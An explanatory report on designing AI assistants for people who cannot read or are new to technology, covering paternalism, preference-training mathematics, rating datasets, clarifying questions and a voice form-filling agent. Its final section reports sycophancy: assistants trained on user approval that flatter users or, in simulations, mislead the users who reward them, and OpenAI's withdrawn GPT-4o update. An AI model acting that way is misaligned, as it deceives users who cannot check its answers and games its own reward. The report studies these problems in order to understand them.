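If the mother reads well, is used to assistants and can easily turn the agent down, one written sentence about free filing is enough. The assistant should then draft the message if she still wants it.

If she cannot read, the assistant should say the same thing aloud and ask her to repeat it in her own words. It should also read her the finished draft, including the fee and anything she is agreeing to. She may have good reasons for hiring an agent, because somebody has to fill out the form. If the assistant offered to take her answers by voice and fill it out with her, she would have a free option she could use.

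If she reads well but has little digital experience, she may not realise that the assistant can help with the form, or that nobody receives a draft until she sends it. She may also mistake the assistant for the ministry and take "filing is free" as an order not to pay. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who kept asking whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right, and who often adopted the AI's verdicts as their own standards without reasoning them through for themselves. Even accurate advice can therefore bypass a person's reasoning if she treats it as a ruling. The assistant should tell her that she is allowed to pay the agent and that it will write the message if she wants, then show her how to file the form step by step.

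Suppose instead that she reads well and is used to the technology, but the agent is her landlord. She knows filing is free, but pays him because she is afraid of losing her room. Telling her again that it's free doesn't help, and if the assistant refuses to write the message he expects, she has to go back to him without it. The assistant should write the message if she wants it. If the landlord doesn't see her phone, it should also mention a confidential way to reach a person at the benefits office. It could also ask whether she has a reason for using this agent, which lets her explain without forcing her to.

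### Does inexperience justify more intervention?

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. A choice made in ignorance of something important is not fully voluntary. Inexperienced users are more often ignorant of how assistants, forms and offices work, so soft paternalism seems to permit more frequent intervention in their choices.

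But the ignorance that justifies stepping in also limits how far the assistant may go. Once the mother knows that the form is free, ignorance is no longer a reason to stop her. Mill allowed the official to seize the man only because there was no time to warn him. The mother's form may not be due for weeks, and she stands to lose at most two days' wages. Her inexperience therefore justifies giving her more information, and it justifies overriding her only when informing her has failed and the harm would be grave.

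If the assistant takes her continued wish to pay the agent as proof that she hasn't understood, it will accept only the answer it prefers, and its soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism. A fairer test of her understanding, whatever she decides, is whether she can say what it would cost to file the form herself and what the agent would do for his fee.

Suppose instead that the message would give the agent her bank card and PIN, and that after two explanations she still cannot say what she is agreeing to. The assistant may hold back the draft until a person has talked it through with her, much as the soft paternalist holds the man at the bridge. This is justified only if someone will call her soon, because otherwise the delay becomes a refusal.

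Many people will probably choose badly even when they understand, as Conly could object. But this is just as true of experienced users, so it is not a reason to treat inexperienced ones differently.

The landlord's tenant is a harder case for soft paternalism. Her choice isn't fully voluntary either, because she is afraid, so the doctrine seems to permit intervention even though she knows everything relevant. But informing her would achieve nothing, and overriding her would take away the option she has judged least bad. A way to file the claim without the landlord finding out would help her, but the benefits office would have to provide it.

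## Whose judgments are AI systems trained on?

When an assistant tells the mother that filing is free, reads her the draft and leaves the decision to her, some of that behavior comes from the provider's instructions and some from preference training. The effect of preference training depends on who rated the answers. If none of the raters needed an answer read aloud, that training does little to make the model offer to read aloud.

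### From choices to a score

Suppose a developer asks a group of raters to choose the better of two answers to "How do I renew my health card?" One is a short sentence with a link to the form. The other explains the steps one at a time, in sentences that are easy to follow by ear. Ninety percent of the raters choose the link, and ten percent choose the steps.

Developers usually train a separate reward model on such choices, which gives every possible answer a score. The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the score of an answer a as u(a). With exp(x) standing for e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, the formula is:

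> P(a rater chooses a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

> u(a) − u(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the health card, P is 0.9, so the link scores higher than the steps by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Since the assistant has no information about whether a user can read, it learns to give everyone the link. Developers normally limit how far this training can move the assistant from its earlier behaviour, so it may still give the steps occasionally, but no more often to users who cannot read than to those who can.

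The formula suits a single person whose choices vary. Here, nine raters in ten always choose the link and the tenth never does. The gap would also be 2.2 if every rater chose the link nine times out of ten, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What happens to a minority with much at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as whether the rater can read. They proved that, with hidden context, standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers.

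The rule amounts to a majority vote when there are two answers, but it can favour a compromise when there are three. Suppose the developer adds a third answer, which gives the spoken steps and then the link. Readers like the link alone best, then the combination, then the steps alone. Non-readers rank the combination first because they can forward the link to a relative, followed by the steps alone and then the link alone.

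| Answer | Borda count with 10% non-readers | Borda count with 40% non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Link alone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Steps and link | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Steps alone | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In this example, the combination wins once more than a third of the raters cannot read. When 40% cannot read, it wins even though the other 60% would rather have the link alone. If only 10% of the raters cannot read, the link alone still wins.

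The rule also ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly from this, while poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

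The same can happen with the health card. Say the link saves each reader one minute, but each non-reader loses four hours because they have to go to the office. Among 100 users, the link saves 90 minutes and wastes 2,400. It still leads by 2.2, as it would if each non-reader lost only one minute.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit from such choices alone, however many there are. The standard method ranks answers correctly when differences between raters behave like random noise of the same kind for every answer, but differences caused by being unable to read are not like that. The developer would need to know how much each answer mattered to people, or whether they managed to renew their cards. Asking people how much an answer matters could give those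 with extreme views too much influence.

### Outvoted or absent

The non-readers in the health card example gave ratings, but the answer they preferred lost. If the developer knows which ratings came from them, it can give those ratings more weight. If there are only two answers, each non-reader's choice would have to count more than nine times for the steps to win, and then all the readers would get the steps instead of the link. Counting each non-reader's choice five times is enough for the combined answer to win when it is available, and readers still get their link.

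None of this works without ratings from non-readers, because there is nothing to multiply. Their absence also makes the data look more certain than it is. If every rater chooses the link, the formula has no finite solution, so the developer has to add a penalty to stop the gap from growing without limit. The reward model then gives the link a larger advantage than it did when some raters objected.

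Giving more weight to a related group does not replace the missing choices of people who cannot read. For example, a developer might count rural women's choices twice because many women who cannot read live in villages. If all the rural women in the data can read, this only gives more weight to rural women who can read.

### Who took part in the rating projects

Researchers have tried to widen the pool of raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from people born in 75 countries. At Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report on an evaluation of language models in India. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI, carried out the evaluation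 with Microsoft Research India and Karya, which pays low-income people for digital work.

| Project | Who did the rating | What they did | Open to people who cannot read? | Open to people who are offline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from Prolific, a website for paid research studies | Typed questions and scored written answers, almost all in English | No | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people hired through a data-labelling platform in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose among four written answers in one of five languages | Not without help | No |
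| Samiksha | Karya's workers, all native speakers of the language they judged | Scored and compared written answers in 11 languages | Not without help | No |

PRISM is now mainly of historical interest, since its 21 models date from 2023. Its most useful result for absent users comes from Kirk and colleagues' simulation of small groups picking one model for everybody. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population better on average than those picked by representative groups of 100, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was people's favourite in only 45% of comparisons with up to three others. A good average score can therefore hide a loss to a minority, even when the data include that minority.

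The study by Kirk and colleagues mostly did not include people with little digital experience. Participants needed fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer, because the task did not work on phones, and 84% had already used a language model in some form. The building worker who sends forty voice messages a day would have met neither the reading nor the equipment requirement. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had to be "digital natives".

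Community Alignment addresses a different gap, the lack of variety in models' answers. Zhang and colleagues first had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the five countries. People in every country varied widely in how traditional or secular they liked an answer to be, and in whether they put security or self-expression first. The 21 models tested varied much less, and their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

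This matters for training because developers usually produce the candidate answers by running a model several times. Only 15% of four-answer sets made this way included an answer with traditional values. A grieving person who wants religious comfort cannot choose it if all four answers are secular, so the reward model's training data will not record that preference. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%.

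A developer could use the same technique to add the combined health card answer to the list. But Zhang and colleagues varied only the values in the answers, not their format, so someone who wanted to hear the steps would still have been given four written answers.

### Karya's workers in India

Samiksha came closer to consulting the people that assistants in India are supposed to serve. The team interviewed 14 civil-society organisations about what people ask. Karya's workers then wrote most of the project's 23,785 questions on health, law, education and money, and native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 models. The project was meant to evaluate existing models, but Bhat and colleagues point out that developers could also use an automated grader based on such ratings to train models.

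The raters and the organisations noticed mistakes that a distant developer could easily miss. Some models answered Bengali questions from India by referring to payment apps and labour law from Bangladesh. Finance experts complained that answers were suited to people with formal bank accounts and knowledge of financial terms, which many low-income rural women lack. An organisation in Nagaland, in India's far north-east, objected that models kept recommending digital and AI courses, although many young people there want to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work.

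But these raters were not the people with the least schooling. In the health pilot for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), 14 of the 15 workers who wrote the questions had an undergraduate or graduate education, and the oldest was 36. In the full study, raters had to be able to read, because they were asked whether an answer contained spelling mistakes.

The project was more open to people new to AI. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) counts 134,565 workers, 58.1% of them women, who work through an Android app. It quotes Nasla, a mother in Kerala who had never used a chatbot before Karya taught her. Such workers can remember what confused them at the start. But before they rate answers, they learn what chatbots are and the mistakes chatbots make, so their ratings may not reveal what would mislead a beginner.

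Low power is missing from all three projects in another way. The engineer seeking asylum could have met PRISM's entry requirements, but she would have been rating a conversation that had no effect on her room or allowance, so her ratings would not show that she keeps quiet when the reception office runs the assistant.

### Recruiting by voice

A rating project could include people who can't read or use the internet by phoning them, playing them two answers and asking them to press 1 or 2. It would still miss people without a phone, so the project would also have to send someone to villages and shelters with a recording.

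People who listen to answers can probably compare only two short ones at a time, while Community Alignment's raters could look over four on a screen. At 150 words a minute, two 200-word answers take nearly three minutes to play, and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the second. Samiksha's pilot also suggests that a project should not ask raters for much explanation. Raters had to record a spoken reason for each score and found this difficult and time-consuming, so the full study kept the requirement for only one question, about local relevance.

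A project can also collect speech and still exclude people who cannot read. In *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, Bali mentions workers reading material into their smartphones. Such recordings may help an assistant understand speech, but they don't capture the preferences of anyone who couldn't read the material.

### Separate scores for different groups

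Recruiting by voice would bring in people who are now absent, but they would be a minority and could still be outvoted. To prevent that, a developcould train one reward model on the choices of people who listen to answers and another on the choices of people who read them. The spoken steps or the combination would then score highest in the listeners' model, however many readers there were.

The assistant would also have to know which reward model to follow. It could ask whether the user wants the answer read aloud, or use the listeners' version for anyone who phones. Guessing from a person's spelling would be riskier, because it could lead the assistant to treat people worse. Each group also needs many raters. In random samples of 100 people, Kirk and colleagues found that chance affected the results so much that the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

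Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that may help when the developer has not recorded who belongs to which group. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range suggests that raters disagree. A cautious developer can then prefer answers whose scores are acceptable even at the low end of the range. The researchers tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version.

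For the health card, this caution would count against the link, which 10% of raters find useless, and would probably favour the combination. It would not help people whose disagreement is missing from the data.

### Public deliberation

A developer can ask a group to discuss how an assistant should behave and agree on rules, instead of adding up people's individual choices. Bhat and colleagues cite STELA, a project that did this in focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. Kirk and colleagues expect that groups may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time.

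This suits people who cannot read, because they can take part by talking. They can also hear about options before deciding, which matters for someone like the widow who may not know the pension is hers. A group can also adopt a rule that no set of ratings would produce. For example, people who can read have no reason, when rating answers alone, to ask that an AI system offer to read aloud, but they might readily agree to this after hearing from a neighbour who needs it.

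Meetings are less suitable for people with little power. The engineer is unlikely to criticise the reception office at a meeting it has organised, so an independent host and private interviews would be better for her. The developer must also be willing to act on the rules, and a focus group cannot make it do so.

### Can someone else answer for them?

Because all this is expensive, developers may instead ask people who know the absent users, or have a language model play their part. People who know the users can improve an answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a woman who asks a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who hits her, and says she doesn't want him jailed. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law. A better reply, based on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New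 Delhi, offers her a confidential number where someone will speak her language.

People who know a group's problems may still not know which answers its members would choose. One organisation told Hamna and colleagues that community health workers liked concise answers, while patients and their caregivers wanted longer, more reassuring ones. If the health workers had rated answers on the patients' behalf, they would have picked ones that were too short. The organisations also disagreed about whether it was acceptable for a reassuring answer to be slightly misleading. Many of their representatives warned the researchers, "We cannot speak on behalf of users".

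Language models did worse as substitutes. In the pilot, the scores given by two AI graders had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the full study, the AI graders ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first of 14 models, while people who scored answers one at a time ranked it last. People who compared answers side by side ranked it second, so the graders may have been partly right about GPT-5. But a developer who had used only AI graders would not have known about the disagreement.

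When Bhat and colleagues showed the graders examples of people's ratings, the graders moved closer to human opinion and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth. A developer who wanted to simulate people who cannot read would also need some of their ratings as examples, and more to test the simulation. Civil-society organisations can suggest what to ask and spot dangerous answers, as they did for Samiksha, but the developer still has to play the answers to people who cannot read and let them choose.

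## How can an assistant find out what someone wants if they struggle to say it?

Better ratings would improve what an assistant offers to people who cannot read as a group, but they would not reveal what a particular caller wants. The assistant can infer this from the caller's past behaviour or ask directly. Both are forms of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants. Past behaviour misleads when callers didn't know their options, and questions only help if callers can answer them and the assistant can understand the answers.

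### Learning from what people do

Suppose a benefits office's records show that a mother has never applied for a child allowance. Its assistant could infer that she doesn't want the allowance and stop mentioning it. To judge that inference, we need a model of how wants and beliefs together produce actions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a common one, in which people tend to choose what looks best to them but don't always manage it:

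> P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b)), summing over every act b open to her

EU(a) is the expected value to her of act a, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The number α sets how reliably she picks the better act. At zero she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two acts and α at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with expected values in place of scores.

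Say the allowance is worth 6 to the mother, applying costs her 3 in bus fares and lost work, and α is 1. If she is sure she would get the money, applying has an expected value of 3 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so she has a 95% chance of applying in any given month. If she has never heard of the allowance, she sees no chance of getting it, so applying has an expected value of −3. Her chance of applying drops to 5%, which allows for flukes such as a clerk putting the form in front of her. A mother who knows about the allowance but has no use for it would also have a 5% chance of applying.

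Now suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the allowance is worth 6 to her or nothing, and then sees no application.

| Assumption about her knowledge | Chance that she values the allowance, after one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| She knows about it | 5% | Practically 0% |
| She is as likely to know as not | 34% | 33% |
| She has never heard of it | 50% | 50% |

An assistant that wrongly assumes she knows about the allowance becomes more certain with each month of silence that she is indifferent to it. If the assistant considers that she may not know, its estimate settles at one in three, because further silence fits ignorance just as well as indifference. Telling her about the allowance would take a minute and would be far more informative than another ten years of records.

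Evans and colleagues built a program that explains a person's choices by looking at their wants, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one example, set in a simple map of a town, a man takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or he may have taken the long way to avoid a doughnut shop that tempts him. The program treated both explanations as possible, and people who saw the same route suggested similar ones. Both are still guesses, even in a town with only a handful of places to eat, and staff at a benefits office have much less information about why people stay away.

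Knowing more facts about a person's behaviour would not be enough to solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate what a person wants from her "planner", the process that turns her wants into actions. They show that even an observer who could predict everything she would ever do could not work out either one, because any set of wants fits her behaviour if paired with the right planner. The mother's behaviour could be the same whether she wants to avoid the allowance and plans well, wants it but always does the opposite of what would help her get it, or wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.

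The last two explanations are absurd, but choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By that measure, some absurd explanations are simpler than a realistic account of a person with ordinary human biases. The realistic account is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which every want is reversed.

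An observer therefore has to make assumptions about people that can't come from observation alone. Some are easy to accept, such as that a poor mother probably has a use for money. Strictly, the proof also applies to asking her what she wants, because her answer is behaviour too. But it is reasonable to assume that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to hide anything. That assumption fails for the engineer at the reception office because she does have a reason.

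*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), a mathematical analysis of yes-or-no decisions, has a more hopeful result. It shows that preferences can be easier to identify when people decide under uncertainty, even if they decide imperfectly. A mother who waits in line all morning for an allowance she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of getting reveals a good deal about how much the money matters to her. But someone who has never heard of the allowance isn't making a decision about it, so an assistant can't infer their preference this way.

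### Teaching a model to ask

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview users instead of having them explain their wishes in the usual written prompt. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the user to judge. After five minutes, it had to predict the user's decisions about which articles to read, when stealing bread is acceptable and which email addresses are valid.

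The study had 388 English-speaking participants. On all three subjects, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph participants had written about their preferences, though on the moral question the difference may have been due to chance. People also found answering yes or no, or judging examples, less tiring than writing. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu when he saw it. He could recognise what he wanted more easily than he could describe it, and the gap is probably wider for someone who isn't used to describing things to a machine. The questions didn't noticeably change people's judgments, which is some reassurance for anyone worried that an assistant might talk people into things. However, the participants were practised internet users, and nobody else had a stake in the questions they answered.

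By default, models seldom ask clarifying questions, which *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes as scarce in practice. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that preference training is the cause, because raters who see only the next reply tend to prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, to a question whose benefit they can't yet see. Their remedy is to have the rater judge whether the user got what they wanted after the user has answered the question and the model has replied. This improved by 4 to 5% how well the models' answers matched what users had meant, though a language model simulated the users.

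*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer conversations and tested the result with 201 online workers who were writing documents. Satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the work took 10.4% less time, so the questions seem to have saved people more time than they took to answer.

Knowing when to ask is the harder skill. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) let a small model ask for clarification when answering questions about financial tables. It asked less often in ambiguous cases (33%) than in clear ones (41%). They then trained it with two rewards. One depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The other penalised the model for asking when the request was clear and for not asking when it was ambiguous. After training, it asked in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones.

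In that training, GPT-4o played the user and had been told exactly what the user meant. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a cooperative user who answers accurately, and that the model may work less well for groups who phrase things differently. The mother may not know the answer to the assistant's question or understand why it is asking.

### When is a question worth asking?

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping game in which a model must work out which item a customer means and loses 0.1 points for each question it asks. An untrained small model asked no questions in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases.

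The same price can be used when the mother calls a benefits office and says, "My money has not come." Suppose the staff know from experience that there are three likely causes.

| Cause | Chance | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The office is paying everyone late | 50% | Wait a few days |
| The bank rejected the payment | 30% | Correct her account details |
| She missed the yearly renewal | 20% | Renew before the deadline |

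Suppose the right advice scores 1 and the wrong advice scores 0. If the assistant answers at once, its best guess is to tell her to wait, which is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average. It could instead ask one question that would settle the cause, with 0.1 deducted for asking. If q is the chance that it understands her reply, and a misunderstanding always leads to the wrong advice, asking scores q − 0.1 on average. Asking is therefore better when the assistant has more than a 60% chance of understanding her reply.

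The threshold is much lower if the assistant notices when it has not understood and falls back on its best guess. Asking then scores q + 0.5(1 − q) − 0.1, which beats 0.5 whenever q is above 0.2. Recognising a failed exchange therefore helps a lot, especially with callers whose speech the system often gets wrong.

Asking also makes more sense when the stakes are higher. Suppose that any wrong advice to a mother who has missed her renewal loses her the benefit, and count that as −2. Telling a mother to wait then scores only 0.1 on average. The best answer without asking is to tell her to renew, which is right just 20% of the time but never loses her the benefit, so it scores 0.2. Even if every misunderstanding leads to wrong advice, asking scores higher when the assistant understands more than half of replies.

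The assistant could also ask an easier question, such as whether her neighbours have had their money. If they haven't, the office is probably late. If they have, it could then ask whether she renewed this year. She is likely to know both answers without reading a letter. Suppose each of these yes-or-no questions separates the causes perfectly and the assistant understands 95% of the replies. It needs the second question about half the time, and the average score is about 0.78, even after the deduction for the extra question. An open question like "Why do you think it hasn't come?" might get a long story that the assistant understands 80% of the time, for a score of 0.7.

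The penalty of 0.1 for asking a question will not suit everyone. It might be 0.3 for someone using a borrowed phone and paying by the minute, and in the simplest version the assistant would then have to understand 80% of replies for asking to be worthwhile. A question may also alarm someone with little power. "Has anyone moved in with you?" could help find out why a payment stopped, but the mother may think she is being investigated and say no. The assistant should first explain why it is asking and what the office will do with her answer.

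### Not knowing which facts matter

In all these examples the assistant knows what to ask about. Often, though, the user decides what to mention, and a large experiment shows that this can go badly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

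| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming a condition. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

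These participants could read, and every fact they needed was on the screen, but they didn't know which facts a doctor would want. Someone describing their own pain, from memory and in a second language, would presumably leave out more. Doctors deal with this by taking a history, and a good benefits clerk does much the same.

The models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. But the 2024 models already did well when they had the full scenario, so greater medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, though asking for missing facts might. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google assistant that asks about symptoms and shows its best answer so far in a separate column. In a blinded comparison, 130 Americans put their own health questions to it and to an ordinary model, and rated the one that asked questions as more helpful and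 more relevant. But they were rating how the conversation felt, and nobody checked whether they ended up with the right answer. A phone line also has no second column, so a caller would have to remember the provisional answer while dealing with the next question. Some public services also ask clarifying questions, including the British government's GOV.UK Chat.

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their performance on a scenario did not predict real people's performance on it. This is a serious problem for research on clarifying questions, which mostly trains and tests models on simulated users. A method that works with simulated users may still fail with people who forget things, misunderstand the question or hold something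 back.

### Filling out a form by voice

Speaking removes the need to type but adds the risk of speech recognition errors. FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi) is a phone agent for mothers who may be unable to read. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (*FormBharo*, 2026) built it with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs health programmes by mobile phone. ARMMAN is piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol low-income mothers in a programme of care during and after pregnancy. Enrolment now takes up health workers' time.

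The agent asks one question at a time, starting with the caller's full name. When she stops speaking, a speech recogniser turns her answer into text. A language model picks out the details the form needs, so if she gives her name and district together, the agent doesn't ask for the district later. Fixed rules then check each value. For example, a phone number must have ten digits, and a child's date of birth must be in the past. If the value fails, the agent asks again, up to a limit. If it passes, the agent stores it and uses the rules to choose the next question. It asks a pregnant mother how many months along she is, and other mothers about their child. A second language model words the question, and a synthetic voice speaks it slightly slower than normal.

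After too many failed attempts, the system skips some questions, such as the name of the clinic, but ends the call for others, such as the district. A mother whose accent the speech recogniser handles badly could therefore lose her chance to enrol by phone, even if she knows clearly what she wants, unless a health worker calls her back.

Dalmia and colleagues tested the system on 960 simulated calls. They invented five callers and wrote 48 possible routes through the 12-field form for each, making 240 scripted calls. Five Hindi-speaking women from two states then recorded the answers in four conditions: ideal, noisy, at a different distance from the microphone, and faster or slower than usual. The test included no calls from real mothers. The speakers read scripted, well-formed answers one at a time, while real callers hesitate, correct themselves or answer a different question.

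The main measure was the share of form fields that were correct at the end of the call. When the language models received a perfect transcript, they got between 93% and 100% of fields right. With transcripts from three real speech recognisers, the median fall was about 7 percentage points for the best recogniser and 14 for the worst. The largest fall was about 41 points, from 99.6% to 58.7%, for one language model paired with one recogniser. The same model got 91% right with a different recogniser. A provider therefore has to test the recogniser and language model together, because good results from each alone don't guarantee good results from the pair.

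The fixed rules repaired some mistakes. Even with perfect transcripts, one language model got 4% of its answers wrong, always by returning a number in the wrong format. The rules corrected the format, and all the final forms were correct. But rules can only catch a value that looks wrong. If the recogniser gets one digit of a phone number wrong, the number still has ten digits and passes. If it transcribes "yes" when a mother says she isn't pregnant, the agent goes on to ask about her pregnancy.

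The combination that Dalmia and colleagues chose for transcribing and extracting answers got 92.5% of fields right, and the rest were wrong or missing. The test used scripted speech, so accuracy could be lower on real calls. It could also be higher, because callers might correct mistakes if the agent asked again, which a test on recorded answers can't measure. Field projects, including one in Rwanda, have also had trouble with voice.

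### Reading the answer back

An assistant can guard against errors by repeating what it heard and asking whether it is right. FormBharo was built not to repeat the caller's answer to her, which keeps calls short, and its replies had to pass a test for this. But Dalmia and colleagues write that a large-scale service would need ways to confirm or correct what it has recorded, since a wrong entry could lead to care being delayed or denied.

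If a speech recogniser gets each digit right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets about one ten-digit phone number in ten wrong. If the agent reads every number back and callers notice four errors in five, the error rate falls to about one number in fifty. The agent needn't read back every field, since a misspelled clinic name may do little harm, but a wrong phone number means that the mother never hears from the programme again.

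"Is that right?" is a weak check, though, because a caller who is nervous or used to deferring to officials may say yes even when the agent is wrong. The agent could read the number in short groups and pause after each, or ask her to repeat the last four digits and compare them. For a choice, it could name both options: "Did you say you are pregnant now, or that your baby has been born?"

Reading a request back also confirms only that the assistant heard it correctly. If the widow says to leave her pension where it is, the assistant might reply, "You want your son to keep collecting it." That may be accurate, but she may have decided without knowing that the money is hers. The assistant should first tell her that it is, and then read back both her decision and its consequences.

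On a shared phone, reading a request back aloud can put the caller at risk, for example if a woman has quietly asked for a private appointment and her husband overhears the assistant repeating it. For sensitive requests, the assistant could say only that it has a message to confirm, and let her press one key to hear it now or another to hear it the next time she calls.

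## Does training on user approval exploit people who cannot check the answer?

Many assistants ask for a rating when a conversation ends, such as a thumbs up or, on a phone line, a press of 1. A caller who says yes when the assistant reads back the wrong phone number may well press 1 too, because she can't tell that anything is wrong or doesn't want to complain. A developer who trains the assistant on such ratings rewards the wrong answer and makes similar ones more likely.

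In simulations, training on user approval has produced assistants that mislead the users who reward it and behave well with everyone else. The evidence about real users is weaker. It shows that people often approve of answers that flatter or mislead them, but not that any assistant in use singles out people who read poorly or are new to technology.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

Preference training can reward flattery, because raters often like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, found that people, and the reward models that imitate them, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, credit it with showing that sycophancy was widespread in the assistants of its time.

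On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

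Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. Because user approval was part of both the training and the test, the test was a poor way to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI noticed within days, partly from users' reactions, that its assistant was telling users what they wanted to hear. A pensions ministry might take much longer to notice if most of its callers have never used another assistant and can't tell when this one is doing the same.

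### What a thumbs up records

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who used the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again.

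Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but flattery swayed them just as much. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This may be a particular risk for beginners who take an assistant for a neutral official source, but Cheng and colleagues did not test that. All their participants were fluent in English. The effects held across ordinary differences in age, personality and experience with AI, so experienced users were susceptible too.

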